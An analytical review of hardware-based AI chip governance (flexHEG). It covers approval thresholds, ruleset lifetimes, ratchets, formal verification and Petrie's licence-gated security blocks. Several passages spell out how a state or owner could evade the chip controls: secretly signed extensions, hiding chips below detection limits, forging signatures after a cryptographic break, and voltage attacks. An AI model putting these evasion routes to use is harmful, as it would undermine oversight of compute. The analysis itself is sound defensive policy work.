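When n is odd, requiring a bare majority makes the two abuses equally difficult. Adding approvers makes both harder, since either abuse takes three states out of five but only two out of three. However, all five states would then have to agree on every new rule. These counts are meaningful only if the approvers act independently. If three of the five are close allies, they can commit either abuse whenever they like.

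The company that owns the chips would probably prefer a small m, which protects it from refusals and accidental lapses, while a state worried about its rivals cheating would want a larger one.

### Secret extensions

Suppose one signature is enough to extend a ruleset. In March, all three states respond to new evidence of danger by signing version 9, which lowers the cap to 10^25. State A also secretly signs an extension of version 8 until 1 July and loads it onto 16,000 H100s in a government data centre.

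On 1 April, everyone else's chips switch to version 9 or lock. A's hidden chips check the extension, find a valid signature and a date that has not passed, and keep running under the old cap. Their rollback counters don't prevent this because A never installed version 9 on them. Aarne and Petrie point out that these chips cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists. In the 91 days to 1 July, they could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations at peak speed, enough for two training runs, each ten times larger than version 9 allows. A could then sign another extension.

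An honest state would find it hard to prove that it had signed no such extension. Petrie and Aarne say the proof would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the state's private key.

Aarne and Petrie propose three remedies, which the approvers could combine.

Raising m, the number of signatures required, to two means that A needs an accomplice, but it also lets any two of the three states hold up the system and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie observe that some people might welcome this, because the two states could use it to demand a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules.

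The states could require attestation, in which every chip reports its version. Once a chip has installed version 9 and its counter has risen, the owner cannot return it to version 8, even with a valid extension. A might answer that the 16,000 chips were lost in transit and so cannot report.

Current knowledge of where chips are would not disprove that. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The missing 16,000 would be less than 0.1% of the total. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s need 58 days to reach 10^26 operations, so a site near that detection limit could complete a full run at the old cap within one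 three-month extension.

Governed chips should be easier to track than today's if inspectors register them at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking of new chips to work because so few companies can make them. They are much less confident about finding chips that have already disappeared. Aarne and Petrie add that A's excuse is plausible only if some chips do go missing, so better tracking would weaken it. They also suggest that states verifiably deny operating licences to missing chips. That would help only if A could not sign the licences alone.

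Each approver could keep its private key inside a guarantee processor. The device would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed and refuse to sign conflicting files. After signing version 9 for 1 April to 1 July, A's device would refuse to sign an extension of version 8 for the same period. A gap in the serial numbers could also reveal a hidden file. If A's published files were numbers 41 and 43, B and C would ask to see number 42.

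Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this system to further research, and some of those details look difficult to work out. A state needs backups of its key in case a device fails, but a backup that lacks the latest records could sign a conflicting file. The device would also have to make an exception if version 9 turned out to be faulty and the approvers wanted to extend version 8. The 2024 interim report had already listed faulty updates and stolen or deleted keys among its open questions.

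None of this would catch extensions that A signed before its key went into the device. A could have signed a series of them, each starting when the last one ended, and stored them for later. The off-switch that Petrie described in September 2025 would prevent this stockpiling, because each licence is issued in response to a fresh random request from the chip. If extensions worked the same way, A could still sign one secretly, but only after the chip had sent its request.

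### Late installation

A state can gain time by installing a new version late, even if it signs nothing in secret. Suppose the approvers sign version 9 on 10 January, and version 8 expires on 1 April. If B and C install version 9 at once and A waits until the last day, only A can train a model with more than 10^25 operations for 81 days. Rollback protection makes this worse for B and C, because their chips cannot return to version 8 when they discover what A is doing.

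If updates were voluntary, as in the case Aarne and Petrie discuss, state A could delay for as long as it could withstand the other states' retaliation. A limited lifetime reduces A's head start to the time left before the old ruleset expires. States still have an incentive to wait, though, and if they all wait until the last day, the new rule takes effect later than it could have.

The approvers could write a start date into version 9. Chips that installed it in January would keep the old cap until 1 April and then switch to the new one, so no state would lose anything by installing it early. But the new cap would take effect no sooner than if everyone waited.

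For an urgent rule, the states could install version 9 in stages, so that each step carries less risk. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar approach for binding commitments, in which the parties take turns committing a subset of their devices. B might update a tenth of its chips and then wait for A's chips to attest that A had done the same. If A did nothing, only a tenth of B's chips would be at a disadvantage.

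### How long a ruleset should last

The lifetime also sets the longest delay before a new ruleset binds everyone. The delay is longest when the approvers agree on a change just after the old ruleset takes effect. The table shows what the company's 16,000 chips could do in that time at peak speed.

| Lifetime | Signing rounds a year | Longest delay before a new rule binds everyone | Operations possible during the delay |
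|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 | 30 days | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| 91 days | 4 | 91 days | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 365 days | 1 | 365 days | 1.0 × 10^27 |

If a ruleset lasted a year, the company could complete ten training runs at the old cap before a lower cap applied to it. A 30-day ruleset would not quite give it time to finish one run, but the approvers would face twelve renewal deadlines a year, and a deadlock at any of them could stop the chips.

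Extensions can lengthen the delay. If the approvers sign each three-month extension a month early to avoid missing a deadline, an owner can hold files that cover the next four months. An approver that changed its mind the next day would have to wait about four months.

Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with ruleset lifetimes of about a month, so that the approvers can fix early bugs quickly. If the approvers later lengthened the lifetimes, they would have to shorten them again before an emergency, because each ruleset's lifetime is part of a file that owners have already installed. For example, a decision in February to use one-month lifetimes would not shorten a one-year ruleset that began in January.

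The approvers also have to decide whether three months means calendar time or time in use. Aarne and Petrie assume that the chip has a clock, while Petrie and Aarne say that either a secure real-time clock or a cycle counter would work. But a cycle counter stops when the chip is off. A state could store 16,000 chips with version 8 installed, and in 2030 they would still have three months of use left under the 2027 cap. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports on how much each chip has run, but this again raises the problem of chips that have supposedly been lost. A rule that must bind everyone by a certain date therefore needs a real-time clock.

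A real-time clock needs power even when the chip is off. Petrie and colleagues argued in 2024 that this would add little difficulty, because the secure processor would already have a battery and attack-detecting sensors that would protect the clock too. If the battery ran out, the clock would lose the date. The chip would then have to stay locked until it received the time from a trusted source. Otherwise, someone could keep using an old ruleset by removing the battery.

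### When a permission lapses and when a restriction lapses

In the basic configuration, the chip's permission to run lapses. A designer could make the restriction lapse instead, so that if nobody renewed the 10^26 cap by 1 April, the chip would keep running without it. The files and signatures could be almost identical, but refusing to sign would then remove the cap instead of stopping the chip.

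| Event | If the permission lapses | If the restriction lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Too few approvers sign | The chips stop | The chips run without the cap |
| The owner blocks the renewal | The owner's chips stop | The owner's chips escape the cap |
| An approver misses the deadline by accident | Owners lose work | Owners can train without limit until a new cap reaches their chips |
| A chip goes missing | It stops when its ruleset expires | It is free when its ruleset expires |

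Suppose every renewal needs all three signatures. If C thinks AI development is too dangerous, a permission that lapses lets it stop everyone by not signing. If C wants faster development, it would prefer a restriction that lapses, which it could end for everyone by not signing.

An unwilling owner could block the renewal, so a lapsing restriction is better suited to the binding commitments that Petrie and colleagues describe. Two states, A and B, could each commit to a cap of 10^25 until 1 July and promise to renew by 1 May. If A had not renewed by then, B would have two months' warning while A's chips still enforced the cap, and could let its own commitment end on 1 July too.

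Under this arrangement, nobody can stop another state's chips, but the protection is much weaker because each state can leave when its commitment ends. Petrie and colleagues say that the chip would have difficulty enforcing a promise to make matching commitments, so the states would have to rely on monitoring and responding to one another.

### The case for accepting vetoes

Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the full veto, so that any one approver could stop the whole industry by refusing to renew. They argue that AI development has global and possibly existential consequences for humanity, so it could be reasonable to require the consent of all major stakeholders. On this view, a deadlock should stop development because the states have not agreed to it.

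If the states deadlocked over renewal, chips that run finished models would also stop, including some in critical systems. Aarne and Petrie think vetoes would be more practical if they applied only to chips used for research and development, while other chips ran under a permanent baseline ruleset. But the same kind of chip can be used for research or to run finished models, so the baseline would have to prevent research.

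The argument also depends on who the approvers are. The technology affects others besides A, B and C, and their consent is not required. The chip also cannot detect whether C refuses because it fears an AI catastrophe or because it wants better terms in a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could form a bloc that counts as one approver. This would give them a say but add another party that could refuse.

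Aarne and Petrie discuss weighted voting as an alternative. States would have different numbers of votes, and a new ruleset would need k of the n votes. A state could block a ruleset alone only if it had at least n − k + 1 votes (they give n − k, which is one too few). If a ruleset needs seven of ten votes, for example, a state needs four votes to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes for a veto, because otherwise the other states could combine against them. A state might accept fewer votes if it valued a check on concentrated power and did not know whether it would ever be the one outvoted.

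### A state that has escaped its own rules

A state is less tempted to veto a renewal when the veto would also stop its own chips. That restraint disappears if the state has found a way around the rules.

Suppose that in February 2027 A discovers a flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware and secretly removes the limits from all its chips. Version 8 expires on 1 April. If an extension needs all three signatures, A can refuse to sign, and B's and C's chips will lock while A's keep running. Aarne and Petrie single this out as particularly dangerous because A would be using an existing advantage to gain another.

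If two signatures are enough, B and C can extend version 8 and avoid a shutdown. But they remain under the old cap, which no longer applies to A. Any new ruleset needs A's signature, so A can stop them from raising the cap to catch up. A can also block a firmware update that would repair the flaw. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could concentrate power in A's hands and drive other states to drastic action. Even the possibility might make the agreement unacceptable to many of the states it needs.

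Each way out for B and C has a drawback. If any two states could approve a new ruleset, B and C could respond to A, but in normal times any two could also write rules against the third. If the restriction lapsed instead of the permission, B and C would be free of it by 1 April, but any state could end the agreement at any renewal. States that can make their own chips could produce new ones without guarantee processors, but that would be slow.

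Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to estimate when breaking an agreement would pay. They give continued cooperation a value of 1 and winning an AI race a value of W. Losing the race, or a catastrophe that harms both sides, is worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins when there is no catastrophe, cooperation is stable as long as

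W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With their example values of W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, a state should keep to the agreement if p is below 0.74. Under an agreement that only verifies what states do, the other side can respond as soon as it detects a violation, so p might stay close to 0.5. The left side is then about 0.68, and the state would not gain by cheating. But if the other side's chips still enforce the old rules and p rises to 0.9, the left side becomes about 1.2, and the state would gain by cheating unless the chance of catastrophe is at least 26%.

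The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. At W = 2, cheating becomes the better choice once p exceeds 0.56. Aarne and Petrie also admit that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting than it is in the model.

They conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on compulsory rulesets, provided that verification could deal with the dangers that prompted the agreement. They make an exception for cases where a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules very briefly, perhaps for a few hours. Detection would then come too late, and rules that the chips themselves enforced would be safer. In 2025 they did not find that scenario particularly plausible.

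## 2025: rules that can only be loosened or only tightened

Even if A, B and C must all sign each ruleset and renew it every three months, they can put anything they agree on into the next one. Dalrymple, who had the original idea for flexHEG, wanted the chip itself to permanently block some future rules.

### Dalrymple's specification

In the February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) set out what a device must do to count as a flexHEG. The owner must be able to trust that the chip will never help anyone secretly read or alter the owner's data, whatever firmware is installed later. The authority must be able to trust that the chip will block forbidden computations, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. But the chip may block them only under policies the authority has disclosed, so that no one can use a hidden policy to shut a company down.

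New policies could arrive perhaps every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency. At peak speed, the company's 16,000 H100s can perform about 1.9 × 10^22 operations in ten minutes, roughly one five-thousandth of a training run at the 10^26 cap. Under a three-month ruleset, they could complete two such runs before the next update. Ten-minute updates would also let an authority impose a hostile rule within minutes of a dispute.

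Dalrymple also wanted the approval rules to be changeable, through "a quorum to change the quorum". One country or a small group could then start the system and admit others later without replacing the chips. Finally, an update should be able to restrict irreversibly which policies can follow it. A restriction that a later quorum could cancel would give an owner little assurance. Suppose state A starts alone and signs an update that permanently bars any ruleset from requiring reports to an authority. If B and C join later and outvote A, the chips will still reject a reporting rule.

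Petrie and colleagues describe an original vision in which chips would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves. The chips would send nothing to any authority, and nobody would need to know who owned them or where they were. The limit on future rulesets was critical because without it a single update could end that privacy.

### Two ratchets

A ratchet is the simplest limit of this kind. The flexHEG reports describe ratchets only in words, so the definitions and examples that follow do not come from them.

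Let P be the set of workloads that the old ruleset allows, and Q the set that the new one allows. The notation P ⊆ Q means that every workload in P is also in Q.

- A loosen-only ratchet accepts the new ruleset only if P ⊆ Q.
- A tighten-only ratchet accepts it only if Q ⊆ P.

Suppose the company's chips now have a training cap of 10^25 operations and may form clusters of up to 16,000.

| Proposed change | Loosen-only chip | Tighten-only chip |
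|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap to 10^26 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Lower the cap to 10^24 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Exempt weather-forecasting models from the cap | Accepts | Rejects |
| Block all work unless the owner files a monthly report | Rejects | Accepts |
| Raise the cap to 10^26 and limit clusters to 1,000 chips | Rejects | Rejects |
| Allow nothing | Rejects | Accepts |
| Allow everything | Accepts | Rejects |

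The mixed change fails both tests because neither set contains the other. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations on 1,000 chips would become legal, while a run of 5 × 10^24 operations on all 16,000 would become illegal. Either ratchet would block the change, even though the company might accept that exchange.

Each new ruleset on a loosen-only chip must allow everything the previous one did, so the chip will always allow whatever it allowed on the day of sale. A tighten-only chip can never allow more than it did on that day.

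A tighten-only ratchet does not protect the owner from a shutdown, because a ruleset that allows nothing is stricter than any other. It makes a shutdown permanent, since the chip would then have to reject every later ruleset that allowed anything. On loosen-only chips, one ruleset that allowed everything would permanently remove all limits. Even a typing error could be impossible to correct. If the approvers of tighten-only chips signed a cap of 10^15 instead of 10^25, one H100 would reach it in half a second. If the approvers of loosen-only chips signed 10^35, the company's whole data centre would need about 100 million years to reach it.

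The definitions also have to cover speed and expiry. A new ruleset might permit every old workload but limit it to a hundredth of its former speed, so P and Q should specify how fast each workload may run. If a loosen-only chip stops when its ruleset expires, the approvers can still disable it by not signing a new one, so the ratchet protects the owner only if the chip keeps its last ruleset after the deadline.

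Dalrymple's requirement is more general than either ratchet. An update may shrink the set of rulesets that the chip would still accept in future, but never enlarge it. For example, a permanent ban on caps below 10^24 would remove every ruleset with a lower cap from the set, but the approvers could still move the cap up and down above that level. The requirement is in effect a tighten-only ratchet on the approvers instead of the owner.

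### Why a chip cannot simply compare two rulesets

When a ruleset is only a list of limits, a loosen-only chip can easily compare the new version with the old one by checking that no number is lower. But flexHEG rulesets could be any kind of program. One might require a developer to test a model's abilities regularly during training, and block further training if the model scored too high.

No general method can decide whether one such program allows everything that another does. To see why, suppose the old ruleset lets owners run a finished model for as long as they like, so it allows workloads of any length. Now take any computer program M and write a new ruleset that treats a workload of n operations as follows:

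1. Run M for n steps.
2. If M is still running, apply the old ruleset.
3. If M has finished, block the workload.

If M never finishes, the new ruleset allows exactly what the old one did and passes the loosen-only test. If M finishes after a million steps, the new ruleset blocks every workload of a million operations or more and fails the test. A chip that could always distinguish these cases could also determine whether any program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. Changing step 3 to "allow the workload" gives the same result for a tighten-only ratchet, provided the old ruleset blocks at least some long workloads.

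Petrie and Aarne mention the halting problem when discussing how to check a workload before it runs, and say it is unclear how much it matters for AI chip workloads. The chip can avoid the problem there by recording operations as they happen, but that would not help a ratchet, which has to cover workloads that nobody has run yet. Because a real chip has limited memory and a limited life, it could try every possible workload in principle, but not in practice. There are about 2 × 10^90 different descriptions only 300 bits long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

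A designer can avoid the comparison by never letting an update replace the old rule:

- On a loosen-only chip, the new ruleset is "old rule OR new permission".
- On a tighten-only chip, the new ruleset is "old rule AND new restriction".

Adding an alternative can only loosen a rule and adding a condition can only tighten it, so the direction of the change is certain even if the chip cannot interpret the added clause. To exempt weather models from the cap, for instance, the approvers would sign only the exemption. The chip would apply the old rule first and check the exemption only for workloads that the old rule blocked, so a faulty exemption that never gave an answer could not interfere with workloads that were already allowed.

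This method has two drawbacks. First, the chip must keep every clause it has ever accepted, although it can merge simple ones, such as two caps, by keeping the higher or the lower number. Second, the old rule depends on other firmware. If an update made the tally count each operation twice, the company would reach its cap after half as much training, even though the text of the rule had not changed. A designer would therefore have to freeze the tally and everything else the old rule relies on.

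### Updates that owners may refuse

Aarne and Petrie think a loosen-only ratchet would be more feasible than most limits on future rules, because it needs no comparison if updates are voluntary. An owner will install an update only if it offers something useful. The company will install a cap of 10^27 if the approvers offer one, but it will keep what it has if they offer 10^25 or a rule that makes its chips report to an authority.

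Voluntary updates differ slightly from the ratchet defined above because an owner judges each update as a whole. The approvers could combine a much higher cap with a reporting rule, and the owner might accept both, whereas a strict loosen-only chip would reject the combination. They could also offer a higher cap in exchange for smaller clusters. However, voluntary updates leave owners open to pressure from outside the chip, such as a law that requires them to install each new version.

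Aarne and Petrie consider loosen-only rules unreasonable for many purposes. Governments would usually prefer to start with permissive rules and add restrictions if evidence confirmed a particular danger. They couldn't do that under loosen-only rules, and they also couldn't add a new kind of mechanism later, such as operating licences.

They also could not close loopholes or force owners to repair a flawed baseline. A strict loosen-only chip might even have to reject a correction that its owner wanted. For example, if the tally missed one type of operation, counting it would take away something the chip now allows in practice. A designer could have the chip compare what the rules were meant to allow instead, but the chip would then need a precise statement of what the approvers meant.

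Aarne and Petrie describe one situation in which loosen-only rules might make sense. After a major incident, governments are convinced that advanced AI is dangerous but very unsure how dangerous. They pause frontier research and assume that any large workload is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. New chips come with a ban on workloads above a moderate number of operations, and the approvers add exceptions as they learn more.

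Almost all the world's existing chips would have no such restrictions at first. New chips with these restrictions might start in data centres that only run approved models, and research could move to them gradually after the pause. Later exceptions could cover most use of finished models and important work outside AI. Because the rules would start out so strict, the approvers would have less need to tighten them.

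But they could still find that they had started too high, because developers keep getting the same results with less computing power. Aarne and Petrie accept this weakness but point out that ungoverned older chips would create the same problem anyway.

A loosen-only ratchet also binds the approvers only on chips already sold, so they can put stricter rules on the next generation. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. A frontier developer would therefore be protected for perhaps four years before it had to accept the new rules or fall behind. Someone running smaller models could rely on the old chips for much longer.

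### Commitments that end

Tighten-only rules suit governments that want to start permissively, and they would reassure a state that feared its rivals might later vote to weaken the agreement. But a rule that turns out to be too strict can never be loosened. Binding commitments, which owners place on their own chips, avoid this problem by adding an end date.

Suppose the company commits on 10 January to a cap of 10^25 until 1 July, and its chips prove to others that the commitment is in force. In March it could lower the cap further, but it could not go back to 10^26. On 1 July it could choose any cap again. The commitment is a tighten-only ratchet for 172 days, so a cap set too low by mistake would bind the company for months rather than for the life of its chips.

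Petrie and colleagues present this as a middle way between rules imposed from outside and verification alone. The chip blocks a violation before it happens, as with any ruleset, but no outside body writes the rules. The weakness is that nobody has to commit to anything. A developer determined to train a dangerous model would not sign up, or would wait for its commitment to end.

The parameter ranges that Petrie and Aarne suggest, such as letting two approvers move the cap between 10^25 and 10^27, are less strict still, because all three approvers together can go outside the range. The approvers could extend the idea by requiring two signatures to raise the cap and three to lower it. This would favour loosening without forbidding tightening, and the chip would only have to compare two numbers. It would not protect the company if all three approvers agreed to lower the cap.

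### Raising a treaty's limit

A government negotiating a treaty faces a similar choice between fixed and adjustable rules. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when a treaty that caps training should let the cap rise. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO in which a series of events, called relaxation conditions, would raise the cap in steps until it was so high that the agreement had in effect ended.

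Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified what had to be achieved for the treaty to end. Their provisions on ending mostly cover states that want to leave early.

Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they show that the danger has fallen, how easily everyone can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. A fixed date is easy to verify but gives little information about the danger, and developers could use the wait to prepare for a rush. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness would be a more accurate measure but harder to verify. An absence of AI accidents is only weak evidence that less restricted development would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause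 accidents on purpose.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose the conditions. If the parties can't agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

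The paper assumes that signatories cannot stop one another's chips. If governed chips did enforce the cap, a loosen-only ratchet would suit the planned increases. A chip with a reliable clock could check by itself whether a fixed date had passed, but an outside body would have to sign a statement that safety research had progressed far enough. The ratchet would let that body raise the cap but not lower it.

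The right to leave would be harder to build into the chips. If all three approvers must sign any change, A could give notice under the treaty and its chips would still be capped four months later. The chips would need an extra rule, for example that a notice signed by A alone removes the cap from A's chips after four months. Finke expects states to want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. That is a serious argument against any permanent tightening, which a state could escape only by replacing its chips.

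| Limit | Who can tighten the rules | Who can loosen them | What happens after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen-only ratchet | Nobody | The approvers | Rules that are too loose last as long as the chip |
| Tighten-only ratchet | The approvers | Nobody | Rules that are too strict last as long as the chip |
| Binding commitment | The owner | Nobody until the end date, then the owner | The owner waits for the end date |
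| Parameter range | Two approvers within the range, three beyond it | The same approvers | The approvers vote again |
| Treaty with relaxation conditions | The parties, by amending the treaty | The parties, once a condition is met | The parties renegotiate, or a state leaves |

### Why Petrie and colleagues revised the original vision

The April 2025 overview of flexHEG, which Dalrymple co-wrote, describes such limits as most likely infeasible in early versions because of the rule language, the permanent firmware and the rulemakers' reluctance.

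The language has to be general enough to express rules that nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what counts as a "backdoor", a "kill switch" or "phoning home" (sending information back to an authority). Drawing these lines is hard. Suppose a ban on phoning home rejected any ruleset that made the chip send a report. The approvers could instead sign a rule that the chip needs a fresh code every month, and give codes only to owners who send in their records by post. Owners would still have to report, even though the chip sent nothing. A ban on every rule that needs outside information would prevent this, but it would also rule out operating licences and trusted time signals.

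Aarne and Petrie say fairness between states is another goal that is hard to define precisely, since a rule that looks neutral can still mainly hurt one state. If a chip could guarantee that no future ruleset would single out a particular state, that state might agree to give up its veto.

Petrie and colleagues also doubted that anyone could justify trusting the permanent firmware before the technology was widely used. They expected early versions to need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors would need a register of the chips' owners and locations, which the original vision was meant to make unnecessary.

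A chip also cannot detect some things governments care about, such as malicious intent, and many safety properties of advanced models are too vague to check automatically. Somebody would therefore have to share at least some information with an authority.

Rulemakers have one reason to limit themselves, which is that companies and other states would then be more willing to use the chips. But this reason is weaker after the chips are sold, because the rulemakers already have what they wanted, so an owner should probably rely only on limits that are in the chip at purchase.

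Because of these obstacles, the overview favored verification without forced updates. Aarne and Petrie argue that in such a system the user always knows what they are proving and can refuse an illegal demand. A government could still punish a refusal under its own laws, but it could not stop the chip by sending an update.

### What cheaper proofs change

Dalrymple was more optimistic about software than about hardware. According to Dalrymple, an American military research programme called HACMS showed between 2013 and 2017 that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs. They do this through formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Dalrymple expected AI to make formal verification much cheaper.

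Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that the company's AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 widely tested open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years. The proofs apply to the compiled code that a processor runs, and Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

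Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so the AI can try again. This considerably weakens the objection about permanent firmware. The part of the firmware that enforces "old rule OR new permission" could be short, and an AI could now help prove that no update can get past it.

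The October proofs show only that programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a simplified model of the processor and operating system. A ratchet could meet that standard and still accept the wrong updates. A proof about software also does not rule out an attack in which the owner disturbs the chip's voltage at the right moment, and Dalrymple considered protection from physical attacks much less certain.

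Making proofs easier to produce helps even less with the rule language, because a proof can't settle questions such as whether a monthly code counts as phoning home. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, find in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficult part is now deciding what to prove and how to model the system.

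This progress helps ratchets more than it helps Dalrymple's broader restrictions, because the property to be proved is simple to state. The new ruleset must allow every workload that the old one allows. The approvers could attach a proof of that statement to each update, and the chip would install the update only if the proof passed. The halting problem would not prevent this, because it rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every pair of programs, and the approvers need a proof only for the ruleset they want. If they cannot find one, they can rewrite the ruleset until they can.

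The guarantee processor would have to check the proof, which might be slow. The October proofs average almost 1.5 million lines per library. A proof about two similar rulesets should be much shorter, and the OR construction doesn't need a new proof for each update.

One of the three obstacles from 2025 is now much smaller. The rule language is still a serious problem for anything more ambitious than a ratchet, and mathematics does not determine whether governments are willing to bind themselves.

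### Signature checks that cannot change

A permanent firmware layer has another weakness, which became more pressing in 2026. Secure boot starts with a signature check in memory that no update can alter, so if someone breaks the mathematics behind the signatures, the check will accept forged signatures for as long as the chip works.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the affected methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Three days earlier, eight large technology companies had backed the US government's call to adopt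 those standards as soon as possible (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

The flexHEG designers had anticipated part of this. Petrie and Aarne recommended quantum-resistant signatures, partly because AI might speed up quantum computing. Dalrymple advised building in the best available hardware for a post-quantum method, because owners might need it during the chip's lifetime.

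But the label "post-quantum" does not guarantee that a method is safe. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature method. No system in everyday use was affected. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack can recover the secret key for a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours, which lets the attacker sign any message.

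On a governed chip, an attack like that would defeat k-of-n approval. Requiring three signatures protects against the theft of one or two keys, but if A, B and C all use the same broken method, an attacker can work out all three private keys from the public ones.

A ratchet would limit the damage from forged signatures, because the chip checks signatures separately from whether an update loosens or tightens the rules. Nobody could use forged signatures to impose stricter rules on a loosen-only chip, but the company could forge a ruleset that allowed everything and permanently escape governance. The company could not escape this way on tighten-only chips, but a hostile state might trick it into installing a forged ruleset that permanently stopped its chips.

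The approvers could keep their own signature check in updatable firmware and replace it when they lost confidence in the method. They would have to act before anyone else could forge their signatures, because a forger could use the same procedure to install new keys and lock the approvers out. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought the replacement of their own cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, but the check at the start of secure boot could not be replaced on any schedule, because it is fixed in the chip's circuits.

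A designer could instead require every file to carry two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, with both checks in permanent memory. A forger would then have to break both methods. If one were broken, the chip would remain secure, but its owner and approvers would depend on the other method for the rest of the chip's life.

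## August 2025 to December 2026: off-switches and chip location rules

In September 2025, Petrie published a design for an off-switch built from circuits that nobody can update, so approvers could not add a harmful rule to it. Thousands of these small circuits, called security blocks, would be spread across the AI chip itself, and each would need regular permission to keep working.

### Thousands of small locks

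Each block does one simple job that the rest of the chip depends on. It might add two numbers, or send data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. It does the job only while it has an allowance:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip sends this number to whoever issues licences, probably by way of the owner.
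3. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the licence. If it is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its job until another licence arrives.

The random number stops an owner from reusing an old licence, as in the version of Petrie's 2024 licences that needed no fuses. Petrie estimates that any one new number has about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching one that already has a licence.

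A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for the signature check. Ten thousand blocks would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The company in the running example has 16,000 chips, so it would need 160 million licences at every renewal, though a computer could sign them automatically.

Petrie wants so many blocks because an attacker usually needs to find only one weakness. To use a locked chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic inside them. A jolt to the supply voltage might get past one signature check, but it is unlikely to get past thousands in different places, especially if they run at random times. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, so it can spend up to $100,000 per chip. Defending against a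 government that openly attacks chips in its possession is harder, and Petrie treats it as a more ambitious goal.

Having many blocks does not protect a chip from someone who wants to stop it. A fault in any part of the chip can spoil the whole calculation, so a saboteur might need to disable only a few blocks. Petrie aims to stop anyone from using the blocks to prevent legitimate work, but accepts that flaws in the blocks could still prevent it. The manufacturer could not repair such a flaw after selling the chip.

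### What the issuer can still do

The blocks' logic and public keys never change. Petrie builds the keys into the circuit so that nobody can set them wrongly later. No update could make the blocks count training operations or report on the owner's customers, so the gradual tightening that Petrie and colleagues feared from forced updates can't happen, at least within the blocks.

As with Petrie's earlier licences, the issuer can still stop the chip for any reason or demand almost anything in return for a renewal. For example, it could require the company to install new firmware on another part of the chip, adding the kind of rule that the blocks themselves cannot hold. The chip also has no baseline, because without a licence its allowance is zero and it cannot run even a small job. Petrie treats how the issuer should decide as outside the paper's scope.

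Because the keys are fixed, a thief who steals a private key can forge licences that every chip with the matching public key will accept for the rest of its life. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to cooperate on each licence. But if three parties, A, B and C, each have their own key in the circuit, they cannot add or remove an approver on chips already sold. C could leave the agreement and still refuse licences for those chips.

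The design is more robust if someone breaks a signature method. Petrie would give different blocks different methods, some of them resistant to quantum computers, so that a forger would have to break several. Some blocks might use no cryptography. Such a block would share 10,000 secret bits with the issuer and request a random 50 of them for each licence, which would consist of those bits. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half the secret. Someone who had recorded them all would typically still have to guess 25 of the next 50 bits, which could take up to 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one attempt a second.

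Petrie also suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular models or approved workloads. An issuer could then stop one project without affecting the owner's other work. The issuer could also decide which models each owner may run, which the simple on/off version does not directly allow.

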